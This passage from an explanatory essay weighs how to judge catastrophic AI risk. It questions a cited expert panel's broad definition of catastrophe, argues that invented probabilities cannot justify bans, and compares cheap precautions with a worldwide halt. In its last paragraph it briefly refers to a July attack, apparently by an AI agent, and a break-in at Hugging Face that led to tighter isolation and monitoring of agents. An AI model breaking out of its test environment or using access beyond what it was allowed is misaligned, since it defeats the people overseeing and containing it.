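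Official thresholds are much higher than this, and they depend on what counts as a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. MIT researchers convened a panel of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk exceeded that level. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy, so its judgments provide little evidence about the risk of mass death.

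This reasoning can go badly wrong when the probability is invented. If L is the death of everyone, even a probability of one in a billion might seem to justify an expensive ban, and somebody could invent the same probability for an alien invasion. The probability therefore needs support from a plausible mechanism and from observed events. The precaution also has to work, and any benefits that people give up count against it.

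Some precautions are worthwhile even for people who reject every estimate of extinction risk. OpenAI responded to the July attack with plans to isolate its test systems better and monitor its agents more closely. Those measures would probably have been worthwhile even if they had prevented only the break-in at Hugging Face. A worldwide halt to AI development would be different, because people would lose medical and economic benefits, and the main reason to accept that loss would be to prevent extinction. A government that proposed a long halt would need stronger evidence that the danger is real and that other countries would stop too.
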